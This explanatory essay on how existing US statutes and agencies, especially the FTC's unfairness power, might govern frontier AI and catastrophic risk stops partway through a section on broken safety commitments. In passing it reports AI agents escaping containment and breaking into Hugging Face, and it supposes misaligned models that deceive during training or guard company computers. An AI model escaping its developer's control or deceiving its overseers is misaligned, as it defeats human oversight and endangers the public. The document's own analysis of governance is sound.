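# Can existing US agency powers govern frontier AI and catastrophic risk?

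## What does "no AI exemption" mean, and who disputes it?

As of December 2026, Congress has passed no general law on the safety of frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Federal agencies rely on statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes, from consumer fraud and fair lending to exports and nuclear secrets. Officials in the last two administrations have defended this arrangement by pointing out that AI has no exemption from current law. Critics agree that current law applies to AI but doubt that this is enough to govern it. They worry most about catastrophic risk, the chance that one incident causes mass death or injury or very large damage. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would set the threshold at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. Critics also worry about loss of control, in which a model acts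 against the intentions of its developer or user and neither can promptly stop it.

### The phrase and its two claims

The phrase dates from April 25, 2023, when four federal enforcers issued a joint statement on bias in automated systems. They were the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business and unfair competition; the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees lenders; the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which handles discrimination at work; and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division. In the press release from the FTC (2023), its chair, Lina Khan, said, "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books." The CFPB (2023) included the same sentence in its own release. In the joint statement itself, the agencies wrote more drily that existing legal authorities apply to automated systems, a line that Consumer Financial Services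 Law Monitor's *Federal Agencies Issue Joint Statement on Potential for Unlawful Bias and Discrimination* (2023) highlighted.

Khan was talking about fraud and discrimination, which were already illegal whatever tools a company used. The joint statement dealt with credit, housing and jobs. The four agencies promised to monitor the development of automated systems as well as their use, but none of them is responsible for biological weapons or software that escapes human control.

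The FTC kept this position after the change of president. In July 2026, under Andrew Ferguson, whom President Trump had made chair, it voted 2–0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement about companies that steer their models toward undisclosed ends (FTC, 2026). The law firm Reed Smith (2026) notes that the commission expressly repeats in the proposed statement that AI products and services are not exempt from section 5 of the FTC Act, its main consumer protection power.

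By autumn, officials were using the argument for a different kind of problem. Over the summer, AI agents that OpenAI had failed to contain broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The administration then began repeating that existing laws apply to AI, according to *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan's column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP. At a Reuters event on September 25, Ferguson said that this was not the time for new laws, but that new powers might be worth considering once officials had concluded that product liability and consumer protection law fell short.

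"No AI exemption" now covers two claims: that general laws apply to AI, and that those laws are enough. Hardly anyone disputes the first. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, criticizes most of what the FTC proposed in July but agrees that AI products have no exemption from section 5. Sayyed would apply ordinary deception law, unchanged, to a company that has no evidence for its advertised claim that its AI replaces a lawyer or detects weapons. The main dispute is whether such laws are enough, which depends on what a given agency can do, to whom, and how early.

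### Where an agency's power comes from

A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it by statute, called its statutory authority, and no general power to protect the public. For example, section 5 of the FTC Act lets the FTC act against unfair or deceptive practices and unfair methods of competition. If a company does something dangerous that is none of these, the FTC has no case under section 5, however great the danger.

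Agencies also differ in when they can step in. Some set rules beforehand by publishing a draft, taking comments and issuing a regulation that binds every company within its scope. A few statutes go further and require permission in advance. For example, the maker of a high-risk medical device must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the device is safe and effective before selling it. Other powers work mainly through enforcement, where the agency learns of a violation, brings a case and obtains an order or a settlement against that one company. Other companies may change their behavior in response, but the harm has often happened by then, although section 5 also covers practices that are likely to injure consumers. A policy statement such as the FTC's has less force than a rule or an order, since it only tells companies how the agency reads the law. Sayyed complains, among other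 things, that the commission claimed its July statement was binding when only formal rulemaking could make it so.

Courts have become less willing to let agencies use old statutes to address new problems. For forty years, under the 1984 *Chevron* decision, judges deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves which reading is best, though Congress can still explicitly give an agency discretion. The major questions doctrine, which the Court set out by name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), also requires an agency that asserts a power of vast economic or political significance to show clear authorisation from Congress, and broad or vague wording is not enough. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that because of this doctrine Congress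 will have to pass a new law before any agency can make developers seek approval for their models. The doctrine would almost certainly apply to an order to halt a training run under a consumer statute, but not to a small case such as a suit over one false advertisement.

### Four checks and a biased lender

It follows that "does the law apply to AI?" is too coarse a question to ask of any agency. Four narrower ones do better:

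1. Whom or what does the power cover? It may reach lenders, carmakers, exporters or anyone in commerce, and a company outside the class owes nothing under it.
2. What triggers it? Some fact has to exist before the agency may act, such as a sale, an injury, an export or a guilty state of mind.
3. When can the agency act? The answer may be before a product exists, while it is on the market, or only after someone has suffered harm.
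4. What can the agency order? A power to demand a report is very different from a power to stop the work.

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with a machine-learning model that marks women down for being women. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers the bank because it is a creditor. The act forbids sex discrimination in any part of a credit transaction, so the bank triggers it as soon as it uses the score against an applicant. The bank knew the rule before it bought the model, and regulators or the applicant can take action after the first refusal. Courts can award damages, and regulators can make the bank change how it lends.

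Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down an applicant must give specific reasons. The CFPB said in a May 2022 circular that this applies even when the lender uses complex algorithms. Fruits, Sperry and Stout (2025), in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, object to the burden this puts on lenders but do not dispute that the rule applies to them. They point out that a deep neural network produces no reasons that a person can read, so a lender must give up the better model, reconstruct an explanation afterwards or pay for tools that approximate one.

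A harder case is a model that never sees an applicant's sex but still approves fewer women than equally qualified men. Lawyers call this disparate impact, and an April 2025 executive order told agencies to give such cases low priority. That policy concerns discrimination law in general, so it applies equally to decisions made by a human loan officer.

Existing law handles the lender well because the company that causes the harm also deals with the victim, each refusal leaves a record, and money can repair much of the damage. These reasons have little to do with software, so no one needs to know who trained the model or how.

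### From training to use by others

The lender comes in at the end of a long sequence. A model begins in training. Its developer, the company that builds it, runs enormous amounts of text and other data through a neural network and adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Further training then shapes how the model behaves. At this stage it has no customers, but it may already have worrying properties. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, expect that any tendency to deceive will probably appear during training, which is also when the developer finds the model's abilities hardest to measure.

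The next stage is internal use, when the developer's staff test the model or use it to write code and run experiments. This can happen before the model is released, or the model may never be released. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that keeps a powerful model to itself and has it trade on the financial markets. They also imagine a misaligned model, one whose aims differ from its developer's, that helps train its successors or guards the company's computers. In each case the danger depends partly on the people and systems around the model, so an inspector who looked only at the model could miss it.

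The developer then releases the model in one of two main ways. It can offer the model as an online service and keep the weights on its own machines, which lets it restrict or withdraw access later. Or it can publish the weights, in which case anyone can copy and alter them and the developer cannot withdraw the copies.

In the last stage, a deployer, such as a bank, a hospital or a government agency, uses someone else's model in a product, service or decision. Many of the facts that trigger current law, such as a sale, a misled customer or an injured patient, arise only when a model is released or deployed. Someone could steal weights from a developer's computers, or an agent could break out of a test, without any of these occurring.

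### Uses, models or companies

Fruits and colleagues, writing for the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), favor relying on current law. They argue that nobody can yet say where AI will do the most good or harm, so a detailed rule written today is likely to forbid useful things and miss real dangers. Regulators can write a better rule once they have seen what goes wrong, whereas a bad regulation, once adopted, faces no market pressure that would remove it. In the meantime, they write, "existing legal frameworks already address most AI-related harms through technology-neutral statutes". They cite the $365,000 the EEOC obtained from iTutorGroup, whose recruiting software automatically rejected older applicants, and the order the FTC won against DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer" that it had never tested against the work of a real one. Liability under such laws depends on whether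 someone was cheated or excluded, so the laws do not go out of date when the technique changes.

They deny that this amounts to doing nothing. Their model is the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004, in which Congress postponed safety rules for human spaceflight for years so that regulators could learn from real flights. The rules could come sooner if there was a serious incident. A large commercial space industry developed in the meantime.

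The spaceflight precedent is a good one, but it supports less than they take from it. As they acknowledge, the Federal Aviation Administration kept its power to license launches, investigate accidents and enforce standards that protect the general public, and passengers signed a form that told them the risks. AI developers need no comparable licence before they train a model, and the public has not consented to the risks. The argument for waiting has a similar weakness. ICLE cites a 1974 paper by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, but the irreversible step in that paper was developing a natural area, so the value of keeping options open favoured restraint by the developer. Waiting to regulate is prudent if the main risk is a clumsy rule, but if it is a pandemic or the publication of a model's weights, waiting gives up the chance to prevent it.

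ICLE would also have Congress bar the states from regulating the design, development, training and validation of models, while leaving them their general laws on fraud, discrimination and safety. A biased lender would remain fully answerable under those general laws. But the bar would displace the rules that states have begun to write on training, including a California law that requires developers to publish documentation about their training data. Federal agencies could set performance standards within their own sectors, but training a general-purpose model does not fall within any sector.

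The opposing view appears in the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a survey from when President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was in force. The institute applied a demanding test, asking whether the government could, without new legislation, track and license the hardware for frontier models, the creation of the models and their spread. Its short answer was "no", even though it had deliberately included powers that agencies were unlikely to use and courts might well reject. The institute also reports commentators' view that section 5 of the FTC Act would be an "awkward tool" against dangers such as weapons development, with which the FTC has little experience.

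Still, an agency might prevent a particular disaster with much less than a comprehensive licensing system. The institute itself thought several existing powers were promising for part of the work, including export controls and the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Its "no" on comprehensive licensing therefore leaves open how much these powers could achieve, separately or together.

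Mark and Scher want the government to approve AI models before release, and possibly before training, because they doubt that regulating after a disaster would work against a misaligned system more capable than the people trying to contain it. Governments usually regulate after disasters. The United States created its aviation regulator after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, and Congress overhauled financial regulation after the 2008 crash had put millions out of work. Mark and Scher acknowledge that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI even if Congress grants the power to require approval.

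Ball and Ramakrishnan think both camps are wrong to target how AI is used. They argue that rules on use come too late for a danger that arose in training, and fall on people who cannot detect it. New rules on use can also be very burdensome. Under House Bill 1709, which Texas considered in 2025, a small business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. ICLE largely avoids the objection about burden, because it wants to apply old general laws without new paperwork, but the objection about lateness applies fully to its position.

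Rules that attach to a model have a different defect, because legislators must define which models count. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. That year OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the threshold. Developers had learned to improve results by giving a model more time to work on each question, which a count of training operations does not capture. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a trigger based on dangerous abilities would be even worse, because a developer could escape regulation by not looking for them.

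They propose that the law "aim its coverage at large AI developers rather than AI models or uses". Their sample text would cover anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. They compare this to banking, where much regulation applies to the institution because one failure in its procedures can suddenly make a sound product dangerous. A drug seldom changes in that way after it is made and shipped, so the FDA can approve it as a product. Duties on the company could also cover things that testing a model would not reveal, such as how the company vets employees, guards its research secrets and supervises internal use.

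The proposal fits the early stages of a model's life better than rival proposals do, because a company exists before its model has users. But it could miss a small firm that reached the frontier without spending anything near $1 billion, either by obtaining stolen weights or by finding a much cheaper way to train. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that Congress might have to adjust the figure, and they leave open how strict the duties should be.

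## Do agencies know what powers they have over AI?

Governing AI under existing law requires knowing which statutes apply and who holds the powers. The federal government has made one general attempt to find out. In February 2019, President Trump's Executive Order 13859 required regulatory agencies to review their authority over applications of AI and send plans to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises agencies' spending and rules. Few agencies published a plan, and those plans ranged from a long catalogue to a single sentence.

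### The order and the template

OMB issued instructions for the plans in November 2020 in its *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, usually known as M-21-06. Much of it is a caution against overregulation. OMB told agencies to avoid a precautionary approach that would hold AI to an impossibly high standard, and to consider new rules only after deciding that federal regulation was necessary. It also noted that the broader legal environment already applied to AI, more than two years before Khan's remark about "no AI exemption". But it conceded that legal responsibility for AI decisions could be unclear.

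OMB gave agencies a five-part template for their plans. Each agency had to list the statutes that let it regulate AI, the information it already collected from companies about AI, the AI uses within its authority, the existing rules that held AI back, and any new rules it planned. The plans were due on May 17, 2021, and agencies had to post them online.

The template's wording limited what it could reveal. Trump's order covered authorities "relevant to" applications of AI, but OMB asked for statutes that authorized regulations "specifically" on AI. Few regulatory statutes mentioned AI in 2021, so an agency that took the question literally could answer "none" even if its general powers covered many AI products. OMB also confined the memo to "narrow" AI, meaning systems that learn specialized tasks, so even full compliance would have shown little about the government's power over frontier models.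 In a technical appendix, OMB mentioned the risk that an AI system might pursue its goals in ways people did not intend, which is close to loss of control, but the template had no heading for that risk.

### Five plans from 41 agencies

In the autumn of 2022, the Stanford researchers behind *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) looked for each agency's plan at the web address OMB had prescribed, then searched the web, the agency's own site and the government's AI library. They found plans from five of 41 agencies: the Departments of Energy, Veterans Affairs, and Health and Human Services (HHS), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and the foreign aid agency USAID. The Departments of Commerce, Homeland Security and Transportation, which includes the regulators of aircraft and car safety, had posted none. The search ended about two weeks before OpenAI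 released ChatGPT.

The figure of 41 was the researchers' estimate. The order applied only to agencies that the leaders of a White House committee had designated, and the researchers asked a committee member which agencies those were but got no answer. Some of the 36 agencies with no posted plan may never have had to submit one, and others may have sent one to OMB without posting it. The count is therefore better evidence of poor disclosure than of agencies not knowing their powers.

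The published plans show more about what agencies knew, or were willing to write down. The EPA (2021) answered that it had "no explicit statutory authority" to issue regulations on AI. It identified no AI applications outside government within its authority and no rules that held AI back, and it planned no new rules. Yet the EPA regulates chemicals and pesticides regardless of how a company designs them, and in the same document it expressed interest in using AI to model people's exposure to them. Its answer was a fair reply to OMB's question, but it doesn't show what the agency could do if a company used AI to design a dangerous chemical.

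In its *M-21-06* (2021), the Department of Energy replied only that it "has no information in response". But the department helps administer the Atomic Energy Act's controls on nuclear weapons information, which the Institute for Law & AI later listed among the powers that might apply to frontier models. A reply like this is therefore poor evidence that an agency has no relevant power.

HHS completed the same template much more fully. According to Lawrence and colleagues, it listed 11 statutes that directly or indirectly let it regulate AI, more than 32 collections of information, 12 priority uses, 10 regulatory barriers and four planned actions. Brookings' *The EU and U.S. diverge on AI regulation* puts the number of statutes at 12. The collections covered subjects such as AI for genomic sequencing, and the priority uses mostly involved detecting illness. HHS avoided the problem with OMB's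 wording by including statutes that applied to AI indirectly. It had also been working on a departmental AI strategy, and the FDA, which is part of HHS, already had an action plan for medical devices that use AI. But such a catalogue is mainly useful to companies that sell health products, and the developer of a general-purpose model may not sell any.

A year after the Stanford search, Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that ten of 23 civilian agencies had met all the AI requirements that applied to them, 12 had met some, and one was exempt. This result is not directly comparable with the earlier five out of 41. The requirements included inventories of the agencies' own uses of AI, so the figure does not mean that ten agencies had listed their powers over companies. GAO told several agencies with unfinished work,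 including the Departments of Agriculture, Homeland Security and the Interior, to review their authorities and send OMB the missing plans. Those three departments agreed and set deadlines of December 2024, more than three years after the original one.

GAO also found that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) had never told agencies which of them the memo covered. It recommended that OSTP send them a list, but OSTP disagreed. By July 2024, more than five years after Trump signed the order, GAO had received no word of any progress, and agencies still had no official list.

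Lawrence and colleagues blame vague instructions and a shortage of staff, expertise and committed leadership. They cite an estimate that less than 2% of new machine-learning PhDs went into government in 2020, while 60% went into industry. A lawyer without machine-learning expertise can read a statute but may not recognize that it covers a new technical practice. According to Brookings, the Biden administration did little to obtain the missing plans. It turned instead to its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a set of nonbinding principles.

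### Two outside inventories

In 2024 two advocacy groups, the progressive think tank Center for American Progress and the regulatory policy group Governing for Impact, tried to do for other agencies what HHS had done for itself. They read statutes, consulted specialists and asked outsiders to review the work. Their report, *Taking Further Agency Action on AI*, covers the White House and its budget office, the Departments of Labor and Education, the housing regulators and nine financial bodies, and makes more than 80 recommendations.

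The two groups concentrated on powers they could pair with a practical step for the agency to take. Their definition is more useful than OMB's because it includes general labor or banking statutes that apply to a problem AI causes. But they covered only a sample of agencies and left out the FTC and the Commerce Department, which they thought were already making good progress. That made sense for a report meant to prompt slower agencies, but Commerce runs the export controls that affect frontier AI most directly. The groups also did not assess how each proposal would hold up in court, though they said this was necessary before any agency acted. They wrote shortly before the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, so some of the 80 proposals may now rest on readings of the law that a judge would reject.

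The Center for American Progress' *Recommendations for the White House To Take Further Action on AI* (2024) proposed a presidential memorandum directing agencies to complete the list of AI-related powers that OMB had requested and explain how they would use those powers.

The Institute for Law & AI instead began with the licensing system it had in mind and looked for any legal power that might contribute to it. It sorted these powers into 11 groups, with the most relevant and realistic first. It also estimated how likely the government was to use each one, in words rather than percentages, which would have implied more confidence than it had. In the table, "training" refers to the creation of models and "release" to their spread.

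| Rank | Legal power | What it might help control | Likelihood of use, according to the institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defense Production Act | Chips, training, release | Already in use to track training; reasonably likely to be used again |
| 2 | Export controls | Chips, training, release | Already in use for chips; new uses likely |
| 3 | Emergency powers over foreign transactions and communications equipment | Chips, training, release | Foreign transactions: already in use; equipment: unlikely |
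| 4 | Conditions on federal grants and contracts | Chips, training, release | Reasonably likely |
| 5 | FTC consumer protection | Training, release | Unlikely for licensing; somewhat likely for tracking training |
| 6 | Review of foreign investment | Chips, training | Unlikely to be used directly |
| 7 | Atomic Energy Act | Training, release | Somewhat unlikely without new legislation |
| 8 | Copyright law | Training, release | Unlikely to be used directly |
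| 9 | Antitrust law | Chips, training | Unlikely to be used directly |
| 10 | Biological and chemical weapons statutes | Training, release | Unlikely |
| 11 | Controls on dangerous pathogens and toxins | Training, release | Unlikely |

Some of these are hardly agency powers. Copyright law is on the list because authors or publishers who sued a developer might win an injunction that briefly stopped large training runs, which would push Congress to step in. Antitrust law could help if the government held back from enforcing it, since developers could then agree on common safety standards, or on a pause, with less fear of a lawsuit. The institute listed almost anything that could produce some of the effects of a licence, whereas OMB had asked only for statutes aimed at AI. The institute declined to estimate the chances of a successful legal challenge, because they would depend on exactly how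 the government used each power.

The two inventories cover largely different parts of the government because one was written with workers, tenants and borrowers in mind and the other with weapons and cyberattacks in mind. Neither has a chapter on the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which can order recalls, or on the cybersecurity agency within Homeland Security.

### From powers to barriers

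After returning to office in January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI. According to HHS's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025), a further order directed agencies to remove barriers to AI innovation. That September, OSTP asked the public to identify federal statutes, regulations, guidance and procedures that unnecessarily hindered the development or use of AI, including rules that assumed a human would do the work. The request covered only the fourth of the five headings in the 2020 template.

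A list of barriers can serve as a partial list of powers, because a rule must apply to a company in some way to hinder it. The objection by Fruits and colleagues to Regulation B is one example. But companies mostly complain about rules that already cost them money. They have little reason to report an emergency power that no president has used, or a weapons statute that no prosecutor has applied to software. Several of the powers that might matter in a catastrophe are of this kind.

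The emphasis changed considerably at HHS, which had produced the fullest list of its powers. In December 2025 it issued an AI strategy that dealt mainly with the department's internal affairs, followed by a request for public comment on AI in clinical care (HHS (2025)). HHS was again examining its own authority, but this time it wanted advice on using its regulatory, payment and research powers to speed up adoption. It drew three priorities from the more than 7,000 comments, according to GovCIO Media's *HHS Identifies Three Priorities for Clinical AI Adoption*.

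Other reviews from 2025 examined how the government manages itself. In September, GAO catalogued the AI duties that federal laws, orders and guidance impose on agencies, but not the powers agencies hold over companies. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, from January, checked whether agencies had appointed chief AI officers and published internal plans.

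In 2025 and 2026, neither the White House nor any agency appears to have published or publicly ordered an inventory of federal powers over catastrophic AI risk. The omission matters more because the administration wants to rely on those powers. Its March 2026 legislative framework opposed a new federal rulemaking body for AI and favored existing authorities in each sector, according to FoxxeLabs' *US and EU AI Governance Diverge as Ireland Advances National Implementation Framework*.

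### What a list can show

Brookings treats the HHS plan as proof that such inventories are worth making, since they help an agency plan and tell the public what to expect. But they can also make an agency look better prepared than it is. Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 might let a president close or seize data centers in a national emergency, but the institute notes that nobody has ever used it and that courts might not agree that it covers AI systems. The Defense Production Act lets agencies train a reserve of outside executives for national emergencies, which could in theory include AI experts, but after decades of underfunding and mismanagement, the reserve had no active units when the institute wrote.

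An agency may also not want a power that others see in its statutes. HHS regulates who may hold dangerous pathogens, and its duty to keep those pathogens from terrorists, if read very broadly, might extend to AI models that help people make them. The institute found that HHS appeared to read that duty far more narrowly. The institute also doubted that HHS had the money or expertise to oversee frontier models in general, though it thought HHS might be able to oversee models designed for drug discovery or gene editing.

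Even the best entries can go out of date quickly. The institute put the Defense Production Act first partly because the Commerce Department was already using it to make developers report safety test results. That requirement came from Biden's order, so Trump could withdraw it without a vote in Congress.

A more useful inventory would record when an agency last used each power, how many people it has to enforce it, and how well the power meets the four checks of coverage, trigger, timing and remedy. It would also need to start from possible events. Suppose a developer's staff discover during training that a model can design a pathogen, and the company continues training it. A list arranged by statute can show which laws mention pathogens, but someone would have to check each agency's powers against this event to find out whether any official could stop the training that day.

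## Can the FTC treat a small chance of catastrophe as an unfair practice?

Suppose the developer whose model can design a pathogen sells public access to it, with safeguards that a determined user can get around. Section 5 of the FTC Act covers most companies that do business in the United States, and an unfair practice violates it even if the company never lied. The FTC would have a good case if people had already died, but otherwise it would have to persuade a court that a possible but improbable injury can be a "likely" one. A federal appeals court has called that reading unreasonable, though it never made a final ruling on the point.

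### The elements of unfairness

Congress set out the test for unfairness in 1994, in section 5(n) of the FTC Act. A practice is unfair only if it "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers", if consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

The practice here would be releasing a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. Deaths are clearly a substantial injury. In a 1980 policy statement, which Congress later used as the basis for section 5(n), the FTC wrote that substantial injury usually meant monetary harm or "unwarranted health and safety risks". It added that it was not concerned with merely speculative harms. It would therefore need evidence, such as tests showing that the model gives real help to someone trying to make a pathogen. The developer could hardly argue that people should have avoided the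 injury, because they cannot avoid a pandemic by not using the model, so its best defence would be that the injury was never likely.

### LabMD and the word "likely"

The main dispute over that word involved LabMD, a small medical laboratory that tested samples for doctors and held personal data on more than 750,000 patients. In 2005 LimeWire, a program for sharing music and videos, was installed on its billing manager's computer and exposed a file containing the names, birth dates and Social Security numbers of about 9,300 people. Tiversa, a data-security company, downloaded the file in 2008 and tried to sell LabMD its services. After LabMD refused, Tiversa arranged for the FTC to receive the file.

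The FTC issued a complaint in 2013. An administrative law judge at the agency dismissed it because nobody had proved that anyone but Tiversa had downloaded the file. In July 2016 the commissioners voted 3–0 to reverse the dismissal, holding that the judge had been wrong to require a probable injury. Inside Privacy reported that, in their view, a serious enough injury could make a practice unfair even if it was unlikely to happen.

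The commissioners relied partly on *International Harvester*, a 1984 case about tractors that could spray hot fuel at farmers. WilmerHale reported that they called it "the quintessential unfairness case." The FTC had found a serious risk of death or disfigurement there even though the accident rate was below 0.001 percent. But there were so many tractors that somebody was very likely to get hurt, and some farmers had already been burned. For an AI model that could cause a catastrophe, the chance that anyone ever gets hurt may itself be tiny.

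In announcing its decision against LabMD, the FTC said its lawyers had proved that the likelihood and magnitude of harm were both high. The commissioners therefore did not need their low-probability standard to rule against the company.

LabMD, which had closed and had less than $5,000 in cash, asked the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, to suspend the FTC's order. The court agreed in November 2016, in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*. It accepted that the FTC could reject LabMD's definition of "likely" as a high probability, but it did not think the word could include "something that has a low likelihood". The court was still applying *Chevron*, which required only that the FTC's reading be reasonable. A court today would defer to the FTC less. However, LabMD only had to raise a serious legal question to win a temporary suspension.

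The final ruling, in June 2018, left the question open. In *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n*, Judge Tjoflat (2018) assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's poor security was unfair, but struck down the FTC's order as too vague to enforce. The order required a security program "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. Tjoflat imagined the FTC returning to court because LabMD had left out a particular measure. LabMD's expert would testify that a reasonable program did not need it, the FTC's expert would disagree, and the judge would find nothing in the order to settle the matter. If the judge added the measure anyway, the FTC could return to ask for another, until the court was managing LabMD's business.

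Tjoflat also wrote that the FTC must ground unfairness in a well-established policy from the Constitution, a statute or the common law. Section 5(n) does not contain this requirement. In LabMD's case the policy was the law of negligence, and the FTC would presumably rely on negligence against a careless AI developer too. A company that loses before the commissioners can appeal in any circuit where it does business. A developer with customers nationwide could therefore choose the Eleventh Circuit, unless the FTC instead sued in a federal trial court elsewhere.

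### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that releasing the model creates a 1-in-10,000 chance each year that someone will use it to start a pandemic that kills a million people. The expected number of deaths is the probability multiplied by the toll:

1/10,000 × 1,000,000 = 100 deaths a year

That is the same expected harm as a faulty heater that kills 100 people every year, and the FTC could clearly act against the heater. If the size of a possible harm can make up for its low probability, as the commissioners held in 2016, the model also meets this part of the test.

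If "likely" means probable, the model does not meet the test. Its yearly chance of causing a pandemic is 0.01%, so it would have to stay on sale for about 6,900 years before the chance of at least one pandemic reached 50%. Raising the number of possible victims to a billion would raise the expected toll to 100,000 deaths a year, but the model would still not meet the test because the probability would still be 0.01%. The strict reading therefore excludes the worst risks if they are improbable enough, but covers much smaller harms that happen regularly.

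The FTC might try to avoid this result by arguing that the risk itself is the injury. Everyone would face some added risk from the day of release, so the FTC would not have to predict a pandemic. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, gave this argument some support in *FTC v. Neovi* (2010) when it said that a significant risk of concrete harm can be a substantial injury. But in *LabMD*, where the FTC had counted the mere exposure of the file as harm, the Eleventh Circuit thought the company had a strong argument that this harm was speculative. Even under *Neovi*, the FTC would have to show that a 1-in-10,000 risk is "significant".

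The FTC would also have to defend its estimate. The commissioners wrote in 2016 that comparing likelihood and magnitude did not require precise figures. But with tractors the agency could count past accidents, and there is no such record for pandemics caused by AI models. If the developer's expert put the chance at one in ten million, the expected toll would fall to one death every ten years. A judge would then have to choose between two estimates that differ by a factor of a thousand, with little evidence to test either.

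### Bystanders and benefits

Most of the people who died in such a pandemic would never have used the model. Section 5(n) protects "consumers", and Congress did not limit it to the company's own customers. LabMD's customers were doctors, but the FTC based its case on harm to their patients. In *Neovi*, the victims were strangers to the company, which ran a website where people could create checks without proving that they controlled the bank account. Criminals used the site to draw money from other people's accounts.

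These victims still had some link to a commercial transaction, through a medical test or a bank account, while a person who caught a disease made with the model would have none. The FTC could reply that some of the dead would be the developer's own users. If one person in ten used the model, and the pandemic killed users and non-users at the same rate, users would account for 10 of the 100 expected deaths a year. Ten expected deaths a year is still a substantial injury if magnitude counts, so the meaning of "consumers" probably matters less than the meaning of "likely".

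The FTC would then have to weigh the injury against the benefits. Because the complaint would be about weak safeguards, the natural comparison is between the harm that better safeguards would prevent and what they would cost. If the FTC instead counted all the benefits of the model, which might help millions of people write software or understand a diagnosis, almost no release would be unfair.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that better safeguards would halve the risk and prevent 50 expected deaths a year. The Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million in its cost-benefit studies, so preventing 50 is worth about $650 million. If the safeguards cost $200 million a year, including the inconvenience to scientists whose harmless questions the model would refuse, then the $200 million benefit of leaving them out does not outweigh the $650 million injury.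 A developer that published its model's weights would have a better argument, because rivals and researchers could build on them and section 5(n) counts benefits to competition.

### The data-security precedents

The closest precedents are the FTC's data-security cases, in which a company neglects its defences, a criminal exploits this, and people who could not check those defences suffer the loss. A developer that let a terrorist get past its safeguards would be in much the same position as a hotel that let a hacker into its computer systems.

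Hackers broke into the Wyndham hotel chain's computers three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole guests' payment card details. In 2015 the Third Circuit allowed the FTC's unfairness suit to proceed in *FTC v. Wyndham*. The court looked at the "probability and expected size" of the harm to consumers, as Alston & Bird noted in its account of the 2016 LabMD decision. This is the best judicial support for the expected-deaths approach, since it considers probability and size together. The commissioners also took from *Wyndham* the idea that a company can be liable for "foreseeable" harm, according to the National Law Review. A pandemic could be foreseeable without being probable, especially if the developer's own staff had warned of one. But Wyndham's guests had already lost data, and the court did not have to decide how small a probability would be enough.

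Most of the other cases ended in settlements. In its *Order Denying Respondent LabMD, Inc.'s Application for Stay of Final Order*, the FTC said it had used the same "reasonably designed" wording in many settlements for more than a decade, including one with BJ's Wholesale Club in 2005. In several cases, companies agreed to delete models built with illegally collected data. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that the FTC could likewise sue AI developers one at a time and seek settlements that require good safety practices and outside audits. The institute thinks this could work as a stopgap that somewhat resembles licensing.

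This probably overestimates the value of the settlements as precedent. They show what companies accepted to end a case, and a developer with billions of dollars could afford to fight. LabMD won even though it had gone out of business and needed free legal help. The ruling required FTC orders to be more specific, but it did not end the agency's work on security, and Alston & Bird's *LabMD* (2018) warned clients not to assume that it had. An order that barred a developer from selling a named model until the model passed a named test would be easier to enforce than one that demanded reasonable safety. But the FTC would have to know which test was good enough. Companies already had long experience with hackers and a set of standard precautions when the FTC began bringing security cases, whereas methods for testing and controlling frontier models are still immature.

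A developer might also object that it supplied a tool and did not make a pathogen. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the FTC can pursue a company for giving others the "means and instrumentalities" of deception. The court in *Neovi* applied similar reasoning to unfairness. It held that Neovi's own conduct had caused the losses, because the company had built the check-writing system and kept running it despite many complaints of fraud. A developer that kept selling a model after learning that criminals were using it in attacks would be in a similar position. The comparison would be weaker if the developer had received only a theoretical warning.

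The current FTC has taken a narrow view of this kind of liability. In 2024 it accused Rytr of supplying the means of deception because its AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Ferguson, then a commissioner in the minority, dissented. In December 2025, with Ferguson as chair, the FTC set aside its order against Rytr. It may therefore hesitate to hold an AI developer responsible for a crime that no user has yet committed.

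### Broken safety commitments

If the developer misled its customers, the FTC could act without proving that a disaster was likely. It would have to show that a representation, omission or practice was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material, meaning something that would probably affect their choices. The advocacy group Free Press (2026) notes that the FTC need not show that any particular consumer was deceived.

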